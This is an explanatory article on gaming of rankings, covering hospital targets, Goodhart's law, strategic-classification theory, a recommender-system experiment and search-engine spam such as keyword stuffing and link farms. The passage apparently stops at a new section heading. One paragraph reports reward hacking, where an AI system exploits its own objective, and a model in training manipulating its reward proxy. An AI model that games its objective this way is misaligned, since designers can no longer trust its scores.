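# Gaming of ranking and recommender systems, on social media and beyond

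## What does it mean to game a ranking?

Gaming a ranking means rising in it without getting better at what the ranking is meant to measure. Search engines rank web pages, online shops rank products, and league tables rank universities. Each uses something it can count, such as links, stars or citations, as a proxy for something it can't. The people and firms being ranked care about their position, and it is often easier for them to raise the count than to improve what it represents. The practice is older than the internet, and one of the better-documented cases comes from English hospitals.

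In 2001 the Department of Health in England began publishing annual star ratings for National Health Service (NHS) organisations. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) explains that each organisation received a single score based on about 50 targets, and that managers whose organisations did badly were more likely to be sacked. One target limited patients' time in an accident and emergency department to four hours. In 2002/03, 139 of the 158 acute trusts (the bodies that run general hospitals) officially met that limit for 90% of their patients, but in a survey of patients, 69% reported a stay within the limit. By 2004/05 the official figure was 96% and the survey figure was 77%.

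That gap may partly reflect measurement problems rather than gaming. Thomas and Uminsky (2020), in *Reliance on Metrics is a Fundamental Challenge for AI*, list it, simplified to 90% against 69%, among their examples of gaming, but Bevan and Hood more cautiously class it as a measurement problem. Government auditors had found weak arrangements for recording time, with some of the information systems more than ten years old, and patients may misremember how long they waited. The survey figure also rose by eight points in two years, which suggests that hospitals changed more than their paperwork.

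### Gaming, improvement and fraud

A *ranker* is the system that orders items or people by a score, or the body that runs the system; here it was the Department of Health. A *ranked party* is the person, firm, page, product or model being ranked, here a hospital trust. The *measure* is the quantity the ranker can observe and uses for scoring, such as recorded hours in the department. The *target quality* is what the measure stands for, which in a hospital is prompt and competent care. A ranked party is *gaming* when it raises the measure without a matching rise in the target quality, which Bevan and Hood call "hitting the target and missing the point". It makes an *improvement* when it raises the measure by raising the target quality.

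English hospitals did improve. The share of patients who spent more than four hours in emergency departments fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004, even though more people were coming in. The auditors also found evidence that patients were more satisfied. An account of Bevan's research by his university, the LSE, quotes Nicholas Timmins as having "no doubt" that the targets cut waits.

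Some hospitals also gamed the target by making patients wait in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could see them within four hours of coming in. The patients waited just as long, and the ambulances could not answer other calls in the meantime.

Fraud instead falsifies the record. The Audit Commission, a public spending watchdog, made spot checks at 41 trusts in 2002 and found deliberate misreporting of waiting lists at three. Fraud meets the bare definition of gaming, because a false entry also raises the measure without raising the quality. It differs from the ambulance case, where the ambulances really did wait outside and the recorded times could be accurate. The distinction is harder to draw online, because a fake review is both a lie and the thing the shop counts. Thomas and Uminsky treat fake clicks, fake reviews and fake followers as gaming, which matches ordinary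 usage.

Much of what hospitals did falls between improvement and gaming. Some brought in extra staff for the weeks when the government measured performance, so patients did get faster care in those weeks. Critics alleged that some ambulance services moved depots from the countryside into towns, which would help townspeople but harm villagers. A measure can therefore rise partly through improvement and partly through gaming, and it is hard to tell afterwards how much each contributed.

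Bevan and Hood nonetheless estimate that roughly 7 to 33% of organisations gamed their targets, depending on the study. The low end matches the three trusts out of 41, and the high end matches the third of ambulance services in which inspectors found "corrected" response times, with suspiciously many calls logged just inside the eight-minute target. Both cases involved altered records. Nobody audited the figures systematically, and a hospital that keeps ambulances queuing leaves no false entry for an auditor to find, so the range probably reflects fraud more than gaming in the narrower sense.

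### Goodhart's law and Campbell's law

The underlying problem is usually called Goodhart's law, a name that comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks tried to control inflation by steering the money supply, and each chose the measure of money that had tracked national income most steadily. By 1975 many of these relationships between money and income had broken down, apparently most severely for the measures the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once policymakers put pressure on it "for control purposes".

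Goodhart recalls in *Goodhart's law* (2018) that he meant this as a "humorous, throwaway line", based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. A second wording, which *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018) quotes from his 1984 book, drops the hedge, so that the regularity "will collapse". The best-known version is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's, from 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The hedged wording fits the hospital evidence best, because waiting times became less reliable under pressure but not worthless.

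The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar view from studying public programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he wrote that the more a society uses a quantitative indicator to make decisions, "the more subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more apt "to distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". This goes further than Goodhart, because Campbell says the activity being measured suffers as well as the number. In one of his examples, American police departments were under pressure to solve more crimes, and a burglar could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, some of which he may never have committed. Campbell conceded that his evidence was mostly anecdotal. Bevan and Hood describe a well-documented English case, later found by a parliamentary committee, in which a hospital met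 its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which no target covered, and 25 patients lost their sight over two years.

### Four ways for a measure to fail

Neither law explains how the breakdown happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four mechanisms:

- *Regressional*: no measure matches the target quality exactly, so anyone who picks the highest scores also picks for error, like a basketball coach who drafts players on height alone, the example in *Embedded Agency* (2019).
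- *Extremal*: very high scores arise in conditions where the old relationship between measure and quality no longer holds, much as a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than its design allows for.
- *Causal*: the ranker's own intervention changes the relationship, as when a developer uses a model of wind speeds to site so many windmills that they alter the wind.
- *Adversarial*: somebody else, with goals that differ from the ranker's, causes the collapse.

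The regressional mechanism can operate without a bad actor, and the harm it does depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) uses the simplest possible model, M = G + ξ, where M is the measure, G the goal and ξ the discrepancy between them. If the discrepancies follow a normal distribution, the effect is very weak. If they follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that enormous discrepancies occasionally occur, M and G become negatively correlated among the top values of M. In a ranking with errors of that kind, the first entry would tend to be worse than the tenth. A handful of ranked parties who inflate their scores enormously could produce such a tail.

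Gaming by outsiders belongs to the adversarial type. The owner of a website or hotel wants visitors, whether or not it is the best answer to the query, and can find out or guess what the ranker counts. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the ranker's measure equals its goal plus some other ingredient, X. The agent knows this and acts first, favouring cases in which X goes together with what the agent wants. When the ranker then selects the highest scores, it also selects high values of X, which advances the agent's goal. For instance, if a search engine ranked pages higher for repeating keywords, a spammer would put advertisements on pages full of repeated keywords, and the search engine would then deliver the advertisements to users.

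They distinguish this from the "cobra effect", in which the ranker creates the motive for gaming by attaching a reward to the measure. The name comes from a possibly untrue story about colonial India, where officials paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The star ratings were a cobra effect, since the government had tied managers' jobs to the numbers and could have removed that link. A search engine can't remove the motive this way, because the top position's value comes from people looking there first.

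*Adversarial* is admittedly a loose category. The writer of *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that it is too broad to be much use and that it refers to agents where the other types refer to statistics. Manheim and Garrabrant accept that an adversary can work through any of the other three mechanisms, so the label identifies who causes the failure and leaves open how. That is still worth knowing. A coach who has overrated height can correct for it with better statistics, and tall players will not respond by growing. Websites and sellers do respond, and each correction by the ranker gives them a new rule to study. (*Strategic classification* is the theory of decision rules whose subjects change their observable features in response to the rule.)

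*Reward hacking* resembles gaming but involves different parties. It occurs when an AI system scores well on its own stated objective in a way its designers did not intend. Thomas and Uminsky mention a re-creation of the Go program AlphaGo that learned to pass for ever when the rules allowed passing. That system exploited its own objective, whereas a spammer exploits somebody else's. The two can overlap in principle. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses "adversarial" to describe a model in training that actively manipulates the proxy by which it earns its reward, though the models in those experiments were too weak to do this. A company that tunes its AI model to climb a public leaderboard, however, is gaming the ranking, because the company is an outside party with an interest in its rank.

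### The claim about social media

Gaming happens outside social media too, although people often say it is especially common there. Thomas and Uminsky argue that any metric is only a proxy for what people care about, and that gaming is almost inevitable once a metric has too much power. Besides the hospitals, they cite teachers and principals in several American states who altered pupils' test scores after officials began to judge teachers by those scores. They also cite essay-grading software, used in at least 22 states, which gave good marks to computer-generated gibberish that contained enough sophisticated words. By their reasoning, the stakes attached to a measure should predict gaming better than the medium does.

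Thomas and Uminsky offer little evidence on whether gaming is more common on social media than elsewhere. They call online platforms "rife" with attempts at gaming and point to marketplaces for fake reviews and followers, but they do not compare platforms with hospitals or schools, and fake reviews are as much a problem for shops as for social networks. Their most specific evidence comes from Guillaume Chaslot, a former YouTube engineer, who collected 84,695 videos during one week of April 2019. The Russian state broadcaster RT stood out for the number of channels from which YouTube recommended it. Chaslot took this as a sign that Russians had learned to manipulate the algorithm. He may be right, but a video can also be recommended from many channels because it suits their audiences, and the RT video in question drew only about 55,000 views. There is reason to expect more gaming where a platform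 ranks posts by engagement, meaning clicks, comments and viewing time, because fake accounts can supply those cheaply. Testing this would require counting cases, and the count would depend on how gaming is defined.

### Who draws the line

On most platforms, the company decides what counts as gaming. Petre, Duffy and Hund (2019) studied three cases in which Google, Facebook and Instagram accused a group of users of gaming the algorithm and then reduced their visibility, suspended them or banned them. Schumann (2019), in *Platforms can't settle on 'appropriate' engagement-boosting practices*, reports that the researchers found the boundaries to be vague and inconsistent, and that they largely followed the companies' material interests. The researchers coined the term "platform paternalism" to describe how companies appear neutral while deciding in their own favour. Petre accepts that somebody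 must draw a line and that any line will be somewhat arbitrary, but she objects to the companies drawing it alone.

Some firms have sold, or planned to sell, help with gaming their own systems. Sax and Wang (2025), in *From threat to opportunity*, describe how FICO, the American credit-scoring company, charges consumers for insight into what affects their scores, and how the dating app Tinder announced, then abandoned, a paid coaching service for getting more matches. This supports the suspicion that whether a firm calls something gaming depends on whether the firm profits from it. The support is weaker than it first appears, because a borrower who learns that debts lower the score and pays them off has become a better credit risk, which is improvement rather than gaming.

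Gaming can instead be defined by the ranker's purpose. In *Gaming the System*, Hill gives the example of a club that admits members by written rules. The rules determine which applications succeed, but the founders have a vaguer idea of the members they want. Gaming means constructing an application that succeeds under the rules but falls outside what the founders want. Hill's search example is white text on a white background, which readers can't see but which draws search engines to bogus pages. This definition also separates tactics that the platforms' own rules do not clearly distinguish. Keywords that truthfully describe a page help a search engine do its job, while bots that inflate the page's traffic do not.

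Defining gaming by the ranking's purpose only partly answers the objection of Petre and her colleagues. Google once wrote that longer viewing on YouTube "signals to us that they're happier with the content", and an outsider can hold the company to that by checking whether a tactic that lengthens viewing also makes viewers happier. But companies keep many of their intentions private, and if the real purpose is advertising revenue, a misleading headline that keeps people watching serves that purpose very well. "Gaming" therefore has a stable meaning only if the target quality is the one the ranker tells users it aims for.

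Calling something gaming does not settle whether it is wrong. Van den Boom argues in *The right to game AI-systems* that gaming can be a legitimate way to contest a system's decisions in insurance, health care and welfare. Some of these cases would not count as gaming under Hill's definition. If a scoring system wrongly rejects a claimant who is entitled to a benefit, and she rewords her form until it accepts her, she gets the result the designers intended. The simpler definition, a higher measure without a matching rise in quality, would count her as gaming the system. That definition is easier to apply to data because it does not require knowing who deserved what at the start, but counts based on it will include some people who only corrected the ranker's mistake.

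## Why does ranking by a measure draw effort to the measure?

Those being ranked put effort into the measure because the ranker rewards it, and faking a higher score is often easier than earning one. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) illustrates this with school admissions. The number of books in a family's home correlates with success at school, so in theory a school could use it to identify promising applicants. Once parents know that the school counts books, they can buy an attic full of them and leave them unread.

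"Strategic Classification" gave its name to a field that is mostly about pass-or-fail decisions, such as loans and college places. The theory extends fairly easily to rankings, since they also have thresholds that matter, such as the bottom of the first page of search results.

### The basic game

Hardt and colleagues describe a game with two moves. The ranker first publishes a rule, f, that accepts or rejects each party based on its observable features. A party whose true features are x then shows the features y that make f(y) − c(x, y) largest, where c(x, y) is the cost of changing x to y. It therefore changes its features only if acceptance is worth the cost, and no more than it must. The ranker scores well if its decisions match what each party deserved on its original features. Because the ranker can predict these responses, it chooses the rule that will score best after the parties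 respond.

Suppose that passing is worth 1 to an applicant and each false point reduces that gain by 0.5, so nobody will add more than two false points. If applicants need a true quality of 70 to be qualified and the ranker sets the bar at 70, everyone from 68 up will pass, assuming that those who would just break even still add the points. A ranker that anticipates this sets the bar at 72. An applicant at 70 can just reach 72 and an applicant at 69 can't, so all the qualified applicants pass and nobody else does. The scores are still wrong, because everyone with a true quality between 70 and 72 now shows 72.

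*Linear Strategic Classification with Endogenous Improvements* (Shrivastava, Manwani and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version of this for rules that use a weighted sum of several features. If changing the features takes the same effort for everyone, and that effort also adds up feature by feature, the ranker can restore the original selection by raising the cutoff by the largest gain in score anyone can manage.

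Their analysis also shows that a party puts all its effort into the feature with the highest ratio of weight to cost. For example, a search engine might add 0.7 to a page's score for each link and 0.3 for each keyword, when a link costs the page's owner 1 and a keyword costs 0.1. Each unit of money then buys 0.7 points through links or 3 points through keywords, so the owner spends it all on keywords, even though links carry more weight. A ranker who expects this has a reason to discount any feature that is easy to fake, however informative it was before. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of likes on a social network, which may predict a page's quality but are easy to inflate.

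The theory is weakest on the cost of gaming, which the ranker has to know. Hardt and colleagues proved that a ranker can get as close as it wants to the best possible accuracy, with a practical amount of computing, if costs are *separable*. This means that the cost of moving from x to y is c(x, y) = max{0, c₂(y) − c₁(x)}, where c₂ depends only on the new position and c₁ only on the old one. For costs in general, finding even an approximately best rule is computationally intractable. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) objects that separable costs are unrealistic, because between any two positions they make moving in at least one direction free. That is harmless if only books count, since throwing books away costs nothing. But if music lessons count too, either a family with many books and no lessons could take on the profile of a family with lessons and few books at no cost,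 or the second family could take on the first's.

### Who pays for a higher bar

Raising the passing score corrects the selection but harms people who already deserved to pass. Suppose there are twenty applicants, one at each whole score from 60 to 79, and the ten at 70 or above are qualified. The costs are the same as before.

| Bar | Unqualified applicants who pass | Qualified applicants who fail | Cost of reaching the bar, summed over the qualified |
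|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 68 and 69 | none | 0 |
| 71 | 69 | none | 0.5 |
| 72 | none | none | 1.5 |
| 73 | none | 70 | 3.0 |

The applicants spend a total of 1.5 on gaming at each of these bars. At 70, the unqualified applicants at 68 and 69 spend it, and at 72, the qualified ones at 70 and 71 do. The applicant at 70 then pays 1 for a pass worth 1, so they gain nothing from being qualified.

Milli and colleagues define *social burden* as the average cost to a qualified party of passing. They proved, for a broad class of costs, that any bar more accurate than the naive one (the bar that would be best if nobody gamed) also imposes a higher burden. Raising the bar past the most accurate one, 72 here, reduces accuracy without reducing the burden. The sensible choices therefore lie between 70 and 72, but the mathematics doesn't determine which of them is best.

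How high to set the bar depends on the setting. Milli and colleagues give the example of an aid organisation that uses a model to decide who gets help after a disaster. A low bar would make it easier to reach the people it wants to help, who are the least able to put effort into looking eligible. But the organisation has little to give away, and each successful false claim uses up some of it, which is a reason to set the bar high. Credit scoring places a similar burden on ordinary borrowers. Milli and colleagues note that even creditworthy Americans routinely do artificial things to raise their scores, such as opening a certain number of credit lines within a certain period.

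### When gaming is cheaper for some

A higher bar could fix the ranking in these examples only because a false point took everyone the same effort. Suppose instead that A has a true quality of 72 and needs 0.5 units of effort to add a false point, while B has a true quality of 70 and needs only 0.2. If the prize is worth 1 unit of effort to each, A will add up to two points and can reach 74, while B will add up to five and can reach 75. A bar of 75 would pick only B, and no bar would pick only A, because B can clear any bar that A can.

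In *Muddled Information* (2019), the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik model people who differ both in the quality that observers care about and in their ability to game, with a measure that mixes the two. Raising the stakes makes the measure less informative about quality, because gaming then accounts for more of the differences between scores. Higher stakes also distort the ranking in the example. If the prize is worth 0.5, A can reach 73 and B can reach 72.5, which is the right order, but the order flips once the prize is worth more than two-thirds.

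This gives some theoretical support to Thomas and Uminsky's view that gaming follows the stakes attached to a measure. It also implies that when gaming is equally hard for everyone, high stakes lead to wasted effort but leave the order intact. Predicting how badly gaming will damage a ranking would therefore require knowing how much harder gaming is for some parties than for others, as well as what a high position is worth.

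Those differences often follow existing inequalities. Milli and colleagues point out that rich people who want a social media company to class them as influencers can buy followers or likes, while others have to earn them. If one group needs 2.5 times the resources to gain each point as another group of the same quality, its qualified members bear 2.5 times the burden, and each increase in the qualifying score widens the gap.

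A gap can also arise when everyone pays the same price to raise their score. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who repaid theirs. When a lender raises its cutoff to guard against gaming, creditworthy black applicants therefore tend to need a larger increase in their scores to qualify. Milli and colleagues calculated that the gap grew as the cutoff rose, at every price they tried. They assumed a fixed price per point and did not observe what borrowers spent, so the calculation is better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

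### When places are limited

A fixed bar protects an honest party from the effects of other people's gaming. An applicant who is truly at 75 passes a bar of 72 whatever the other applicants do. Rankings seldom work like this, because only one page can be first and a college has only so many places. *Strategic Ranking*, a 2022 paper by Lydia Liu, Nikhil Garg and Christian Borgs, models competition in which the reward depends on a party's rank after everyone has made their effort.

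When places are limited, the score needed to win one depends on how far the runner-up could inflate its own. Suppose there is one place worth 1, the two best applicants have true scores of 72 and 71, and each false point costs either of them 0.5. The second can afford to show 73, since two false points cost as much as the place is worth. To be safe, the first must show slightly more than 73, which costs just over 0.5 and gets it only the place it would have had if nobody gamed. The ranking still comes out in the right order, so an observer who checked only the order would see nothing wrong.

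Competition also leads parties who dislike gaming a measure to do it anyway, because an applicant who refuses on principle loses to one who doesn't.

### When effort becomes improvement

The discussion so far has treated effort as fake, but parties can also respond to a measure with real work, at the expense of work that isn't measured. An older economic model, from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's 1991 paper *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses*, describes an employee who divides limited effort between several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. Paying more for the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, so an employer who needs both may do better to pay a flat salary. The English hospital that postponed follow-up eye appointments fits this model well, since it really did see its new patients.

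Whether a rule can bring about improvement depends on how much effort improving takes compared with gaming. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, first published in 2019, that a ranker can induce an activity only if no mix of other activities would raise every feature by at least as much for less effort. Suppose that an hour of study takes a student 1 unit of effort and adds a point to both exam and homework marks, while cheating in the exam or copying homework takes 0.6 units and adds a point to that mark alone. If the school counts only the exam, cheating takes less effort. If it counts both equally, cheating on both takes 1.2 units and studying takes 1, so the student studies, even though cheating is no harder than before.

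To use this condition, the ranker must know which activities are improvements, and ordinary data won't show which ones are. Children with more books at home may do better at school because the books help them, or because educated parents both buy books and help with homework. The correlation would look the same in either case, but only in the first would buying and reading more books help. John Miller, Smitha Milli and Moritz Hardt argued in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020) that designing a rule to encourage improvement requires solving a causal inference problem. The definition of gaming used so far has the same difficulty, because saying that a measure rose "without a matching rise in the target quality" is a claim about cause and effect that the measure alone can't confirm.

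Shrivastava and colleagues avoid the causal question by assuming that somebody who moves from 69 to 71 takes on the average chances of a person at 71. The anti-gaming bar is then too strict, because some of the people it keeps out would have become qualified by reaching it. In the simplest case, with one feature, they prove that the best bar lies between the naive bar and the anti-gaming bar, which are 70 and 72 in the running example. They also find that a ranker who has to choose between the two would generally do better with the anti-gaming bar.

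It is a strong assumption that the relationship between measure and quality survives people's attempts to exploit it, and it contradicts Goodhart's law. The researchers defend it for features that are skills or substantive credentials rather than signals, and there it seems reasonable. A training course may well make someone better at a job, but under the same assumption the attic full of books would also count as an improvement.

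If gaming and improvement raise the same single feature, and gaming takes less effort, nobody facing a one-off test will improve. *Multi-Level Strategic Classification* (Huang, Alkarmi and Liu, 2026) examines whether repeated tests can make improvement worthwhile. In its model, a party moves up or down through levels, each with a higher reward than the one below. Real skill carries over to the next round, though some of it decays, whereas a gamed point counts only once. Let c⁺ be the effort needed to gain a real point, γ the share of skill that survives to the next round, and β the weight the party gives the next round relative to this one. Gaining a real point today saves the party from having to gain γ of a point next time, which is worth βγc⁺ now. The effective effort per real point is then (1 − βγ)c⁺.

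If gaining a point through real improvement takes 1 unit of effort and gaining it through gaming takes 0.4, a one-off test produces only gaming. Repeated tests can produce improvement because skill carries over between rounds. If 80% of skill carries over (γ = 0.8) and people value the next round at 90% of the current one (β = 0.9), the effective effort for a real point drops to 0.28, which is less than gaming takes. If half the skill fades each round, the effective effort is 0.55, which is more than gaming takes, and no set of tests will produce improvement.

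Even under favourable conditions, the bar has to be in the right place to encourage honest effort. Huang and colleagues analyse a ladder with two levels, where holding the higher level also boosts skill, as a strong exam result might bring a student more of the teacher's attention. If the bar is so low that this boost outweighs the decay in skill, a party improves at most a little and games the rest of the way. If the bar is somewhat higher, parties that can reach it improve honestly and the others do nothing. If it is higher still, parties close to the bar improve, while those further away resort to gaming. At the top of the range, everyone who can reach the bar does so by gaming. Huang and colleagues also prove that, under what they call mild conditions, a well-designed sequence of bars can lead a party to any level by honest effort alone.

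A companion paper by Huang, Alkarmi and Liu (2026), *Sequential Strategic Classification with Multi-Stage Selective Classifiers*, compares parties that never game with parties that never improve. Those that never game can do better in the long run if each test is only slightly harder than the last. Under other rules, gaming is more successful, and completely unqualified parties reach very high levels.

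These results depend on gamed points vanishing after each round. That assumption fits reasonably well for cramming for an exam or bringing in extra hospital staff for the weeks when the government is measuring. It fits less well for bought followers, which may stay on an account for years. If gamed points lasted as long as real ones, improvement would lose the advantage it has in the model.

### When the ranker keeps adjusting

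Even without data on how hard it is for each person to change their behavior, a ranker can adjust its rule based on how people respond. But each new rule changes how people behave, and so changes the data used to set the next one. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) studies such cases. A prediction is *performative* if making it changes the thing it predicts. A rule is at a *stable point* if it is the best rule for the data it produces, so retraining on those data gives the same rule.

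With the bar at 70, three of the twenty applicants, those at 68, 69 and 70, all show 70. The ranker later learns that two of them were unqualified. Rejecting everyone who showed 70 would have meant one mistake instead of two, so the ranker raises the bar to 71. The applicants at 69, 70 and 71 now all show 71, and only one of them is unqualified. No other bar would have done better on these data, so the ranker stops adjusting.

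Bars of 71 and 72 are both stable, but a bar of 71 lets one unqualified applicant through, while a bar of 72 makes no mistakes. A ranker that starts at 70 and follows its data never reaches 72. This is why Perdomo and colleagues distinguish stable rules from optimal ones. They also proved that retraining reaches a stable rule if people respond mildly enough to changes in the rule and the measure of error is mathematically well behaved. When people respond strongly, retraining may never reach one.

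Settling early can reduce the burden on qualified applicants. Milli and colleagues showed that, in their model, neither side wants to change its behaviour at any bar within a certain range. The highest bar in that range is the most accurate, but the lower ones put a smaller burden on the qualified. In the example, stopping at 71 puts a total burden of 0.5 on the qualified applicants, compared with 1.5 at 72.

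### Do people respond to the rule?

The models assume that ranked parties know the rule and respond to it sensibly. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, and it beat a standard classifier even when there was little gaming. But they modelled how hard it would be for spammers to change their messages, so the result is better evidence about the classifier than about how spammers behave.

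In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested this response directly in listeners who receive recommendations. They built a music player, recruited 750 people online and analysed the behaviour of 657. Each person listened for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose songs at random regardless of what people clicked, so differences between groups could not come from the recommendations.

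The researchers told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and told the other half that the study was about the general population's tastes. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would now favor listening time, and gave a third group no information.

People who were told that likes counted liked or disliked 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 among those told that listening time counted. That is about 1.8 times as many (the paper's abstract gives 1.9). The group given no information fell roughly in the middle. People who believed that listening time counted varied it somewhat more from song to song, but the difference was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

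Participants may simply have been following hints in the instructions. Cen and colleagues reply that the listening-time group used fewer likes than the uninformed group, although its instructions never mentioned likes. They also point out that participants who expected recommendations liked or disliked 3.6 more songs than the others and skipped three more within the first five seconds, without being told to do either. This second result is better evidence, though the promise of recommendations may also have made people pay more attention in general.

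In theory, people who expected recommendations should have responded more strongly to the information about the algorithm, because they had more to gain from following it, but the researchers found no clear sign that they did. Cen and colleagues suggest that this was because people already believed likes were the best way to influence a recommender. It is also possible that people adapt to whatever a system emphasises, whether or not they stand to gain.

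The survey answers are less reliable than the clicks. In an undated draft of the study by Cen and colleagues, 60% of the participants who expected recommendations said that they had changed their behaviour between sessions, compared with 41% of the others. The draft describes this result as 60% of participants reporting that they strategised. The 2024 version gives a figure of 53% for all participants and finds no significant difference between the two groups. Some of those people may have changed their behaviour only because they were getting used to the player.

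The two versions differ even more on how many people strategise on the platforms they use. In the 2024 version, ChatGPT sorted the written answers and classed about 47% of participants as definitely strategising. In the draft, the researchers sorted the answers by hand and put the share at about 20%.

People often described trying to help the recommender. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up to hear similar bands. Others avoided liking songs they enjoyed because they didn't want a feed full of the same artist. A like then stops being a reliable sign that somebody enjoyed a song, even though the listener and the platform both want better recommendations. These strategic likes also make experiments on platforms harder to interpret. If a new algorithm produces more likes, users may prefer what it shows them, or they may be clicking more to try to steer it somewhere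 else.

Sellers, authors and website owners have more at stake than a listener with a ten-minute playlist, so they probably respond more strongly, but this experiment can't confirm it. They also don't usually have a researcher to tell them what the algorithm counts. Milli and colleagues mention self-published romance authors who used private chat groups to share ways of gaming Amazon's book recommendations. In such cases knowledge of the rule spreads gradually, and Milli and colleagues suggest that a ranker should also raise its standard gradually.

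## How have websites gamed search engines?

Search engines try to rank pages by relevance, meaning how useful a page is to the person who typed the query. Website owners don't know exactly how a search engine measures this, but they can see which pages come first and try to work out why. Search companies have changed their measures repeatedly since the 1990s, partly because website owners kept working out what they were.

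### Matching words

A search engine has to guess what a user wants based on very few words. In a 1999 study, users of AltaVista, a major search engine before Google, typed 2.35 words per query on average. A query of two city names might come from someone planning a journey or someone comparing the cost of living.

Early search engines mostly ranked pages by how well their words matched the query. The simplest such score would be the share of a page's words that match. For the query "mortgage", a 200-word guide that uses the word four times would score 2%, and a 200-word page that uses it 50 times would score 25%. Repeating a word (*keyword stuffing*) takes almost no effort, and site owners can avoid putting readers off by printing the extra words in the background colour.

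Search companies kept their ranking formulas secret, so Deepak P, Steinhoff and Simoes (2024), in *On the Political Economy of Link-based Web Search*, infer them from the tricks people used. Keyword stuffing and hidden text were major tactics in the 1990s, which suggests that engines ranked pages partly by the number of matching words. Stuffing is riskier today because ranking functions often include an estimate of a page's quality, which falls when the owner fills the page with keywords (Tennenholtz and Kurland, *Rethinking Search Engines and Recommendation Systems*).

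Deepak P and colleagues classify keyword stuffing as the adversarial kind of Goodhart's law. They doubt that secrecy can protect a measure from many intelligent adversaries, and they repeat a suggestion from earlier work to pick a simple measure that adversaries can barely influence. Links between websites looked like such a measure, because a page's owner writes all its words but doesn't decide whether other people link to it.

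### Counting links

Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, built their search engine around links in the late 1990s. Their algorithm, PageRank, gives a page a high score if many pages link to it, and counts a link for more if it comes from a page that itself scores highly. In the version where all the scores on the web add up to 1, the score of page p is

PR(p) = (1 − d)/N + d × Σ PR(q)/L(q)

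N is the number of pages on the web, the sum covers every page q that links to p, and L(q) is the number of links on page q. The constant d is usually 0.85. PR(p) can be read as the long-run share of time that a person clicking links at random spends on page p. At each step, they follow a link on the current page with probability d, and otherwise jump to a random page on the web.

PageRank doesn't depend on the query, so an engine still has to combine it with word matching. It makes keyword stuffing less useful, because a page full of keywords has a very low score if nobody links to it. But the random jump gives every page a small score, even if nobody visits it, and links can pass that score on. An owner can therefore create a *link farm*, a set of pages that exist only to link to the page they want to promote.

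In units of (1 − d)/N, a page without inbound links scores 1. If its owner builds a farm of ten more pages that have no inbound links and link only to the first page, each of the ten scores 1 and passes on 0.85. This raises the first page's score to 1 + 10 × 0.85 = 9.5.

The owner can do much better by linking back. If the promoted page links to all ten farm pages and to nothing else, each of them receives a tenth of 0.85 of its score. Writing t for the promoted page's score and f for the score of each farm page,

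f = 1 + 0.085t

t = 1 + 8.5f

Substituting the first equation into the second gives t = 9.5 + 0.7225t, so t = 9.5/0.2775, or about 34. The promoted page is no more useful to readers, but the random clicker can now leave the eleven pages only by jumping, and until it jumps, it returns to the promoted page on every second click.

| Arrangement | Score of the promoted page |
|---|---|
| No inbound links | 1 |
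| Ten farm pages link to it | 9.5 |
| It also links back to all ten | about 34 |
| The same with 100 farm pages | about 310 |

Farms are a crude method, though, because each page passes on so little score. One link from an established page with a score of 1,000 and 20 outgoing links passes on 0.85 × 1,000/20 = 42.5, as much as 50 farm pages. An owner who can't earn such a link may be able to buy one. Page, Brin and two colleagues foresaw this in *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), but expected the cost to keep it under control. The theory of strategic classification suggests that the price matters only relative to the reward, and the top position on Google was worth a great deal to a large shop.

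### Link buying and the updates of 2011 and 2012

The best-known case of link buying involves J.C. Penney, an American department store. David Segal reported in *The Dirty Little Secrets of Search*, a New York Times article of February 2011, that the store had come first on Google for searches such as "dresses", "bedding" and "area rugs" for months, including the Christmas season. The newspaper consulted a search specialist, who found 2,015 pages with phrases like "casual dresses" or "evening dresses" that linked to the store's page for dresses. Many were on sites unrelated to clothes.

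Google's guidelines already prohibited paying for links to improve a page's rank, and its staff manually demoted J.C. Penney after the newspaper contacted them. In results for "Samsonite carry on luggage", the store fell from first place to 71st within about two hours. The company said it had known nothing about the links, and it dismissed its search consultants.

J.C. Penney sold dresses and luggage, so a shopper who clicked on the first result was not badly served. The gaming mainly harmed shops that would otherwise have ranked higher. It is hard to say how much the demotion corrected the ranking, because 71st place was probably as far from what the store deserved as first place had been.

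Demoting sites by hand doesn't scale to the whole web, and Google made two large changes to its automatic ranking in the following months. The first, Panda, came out later in February 2011. It targeted sites that copied their content from elsewhere or added little of value, and Google said it noticeably affected 11.8% of American queries. The second, Penguin, followed in April 2012 and targeted keyword stuffing and link schemes. Google said it affected about 3.1% of queries in English. These percentages count searches whose results changed, whether or not they improved.

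Penguin also created a new way to game the ranking, because a business could lower a competitor's position by buying bad links that pointed to the competitor's site. In October 2012 Google gave site owners a tool for disowning links they didn't want, and in 2016 it changed Penguin so that it mostly discounted spam links instead of demoting the whole site. Discounting removes the reason to attack a rival, but it also makes link buying less risky, since a buyer who gets caught loses little more than the price of the links.

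### Mass production and borrowed reputation

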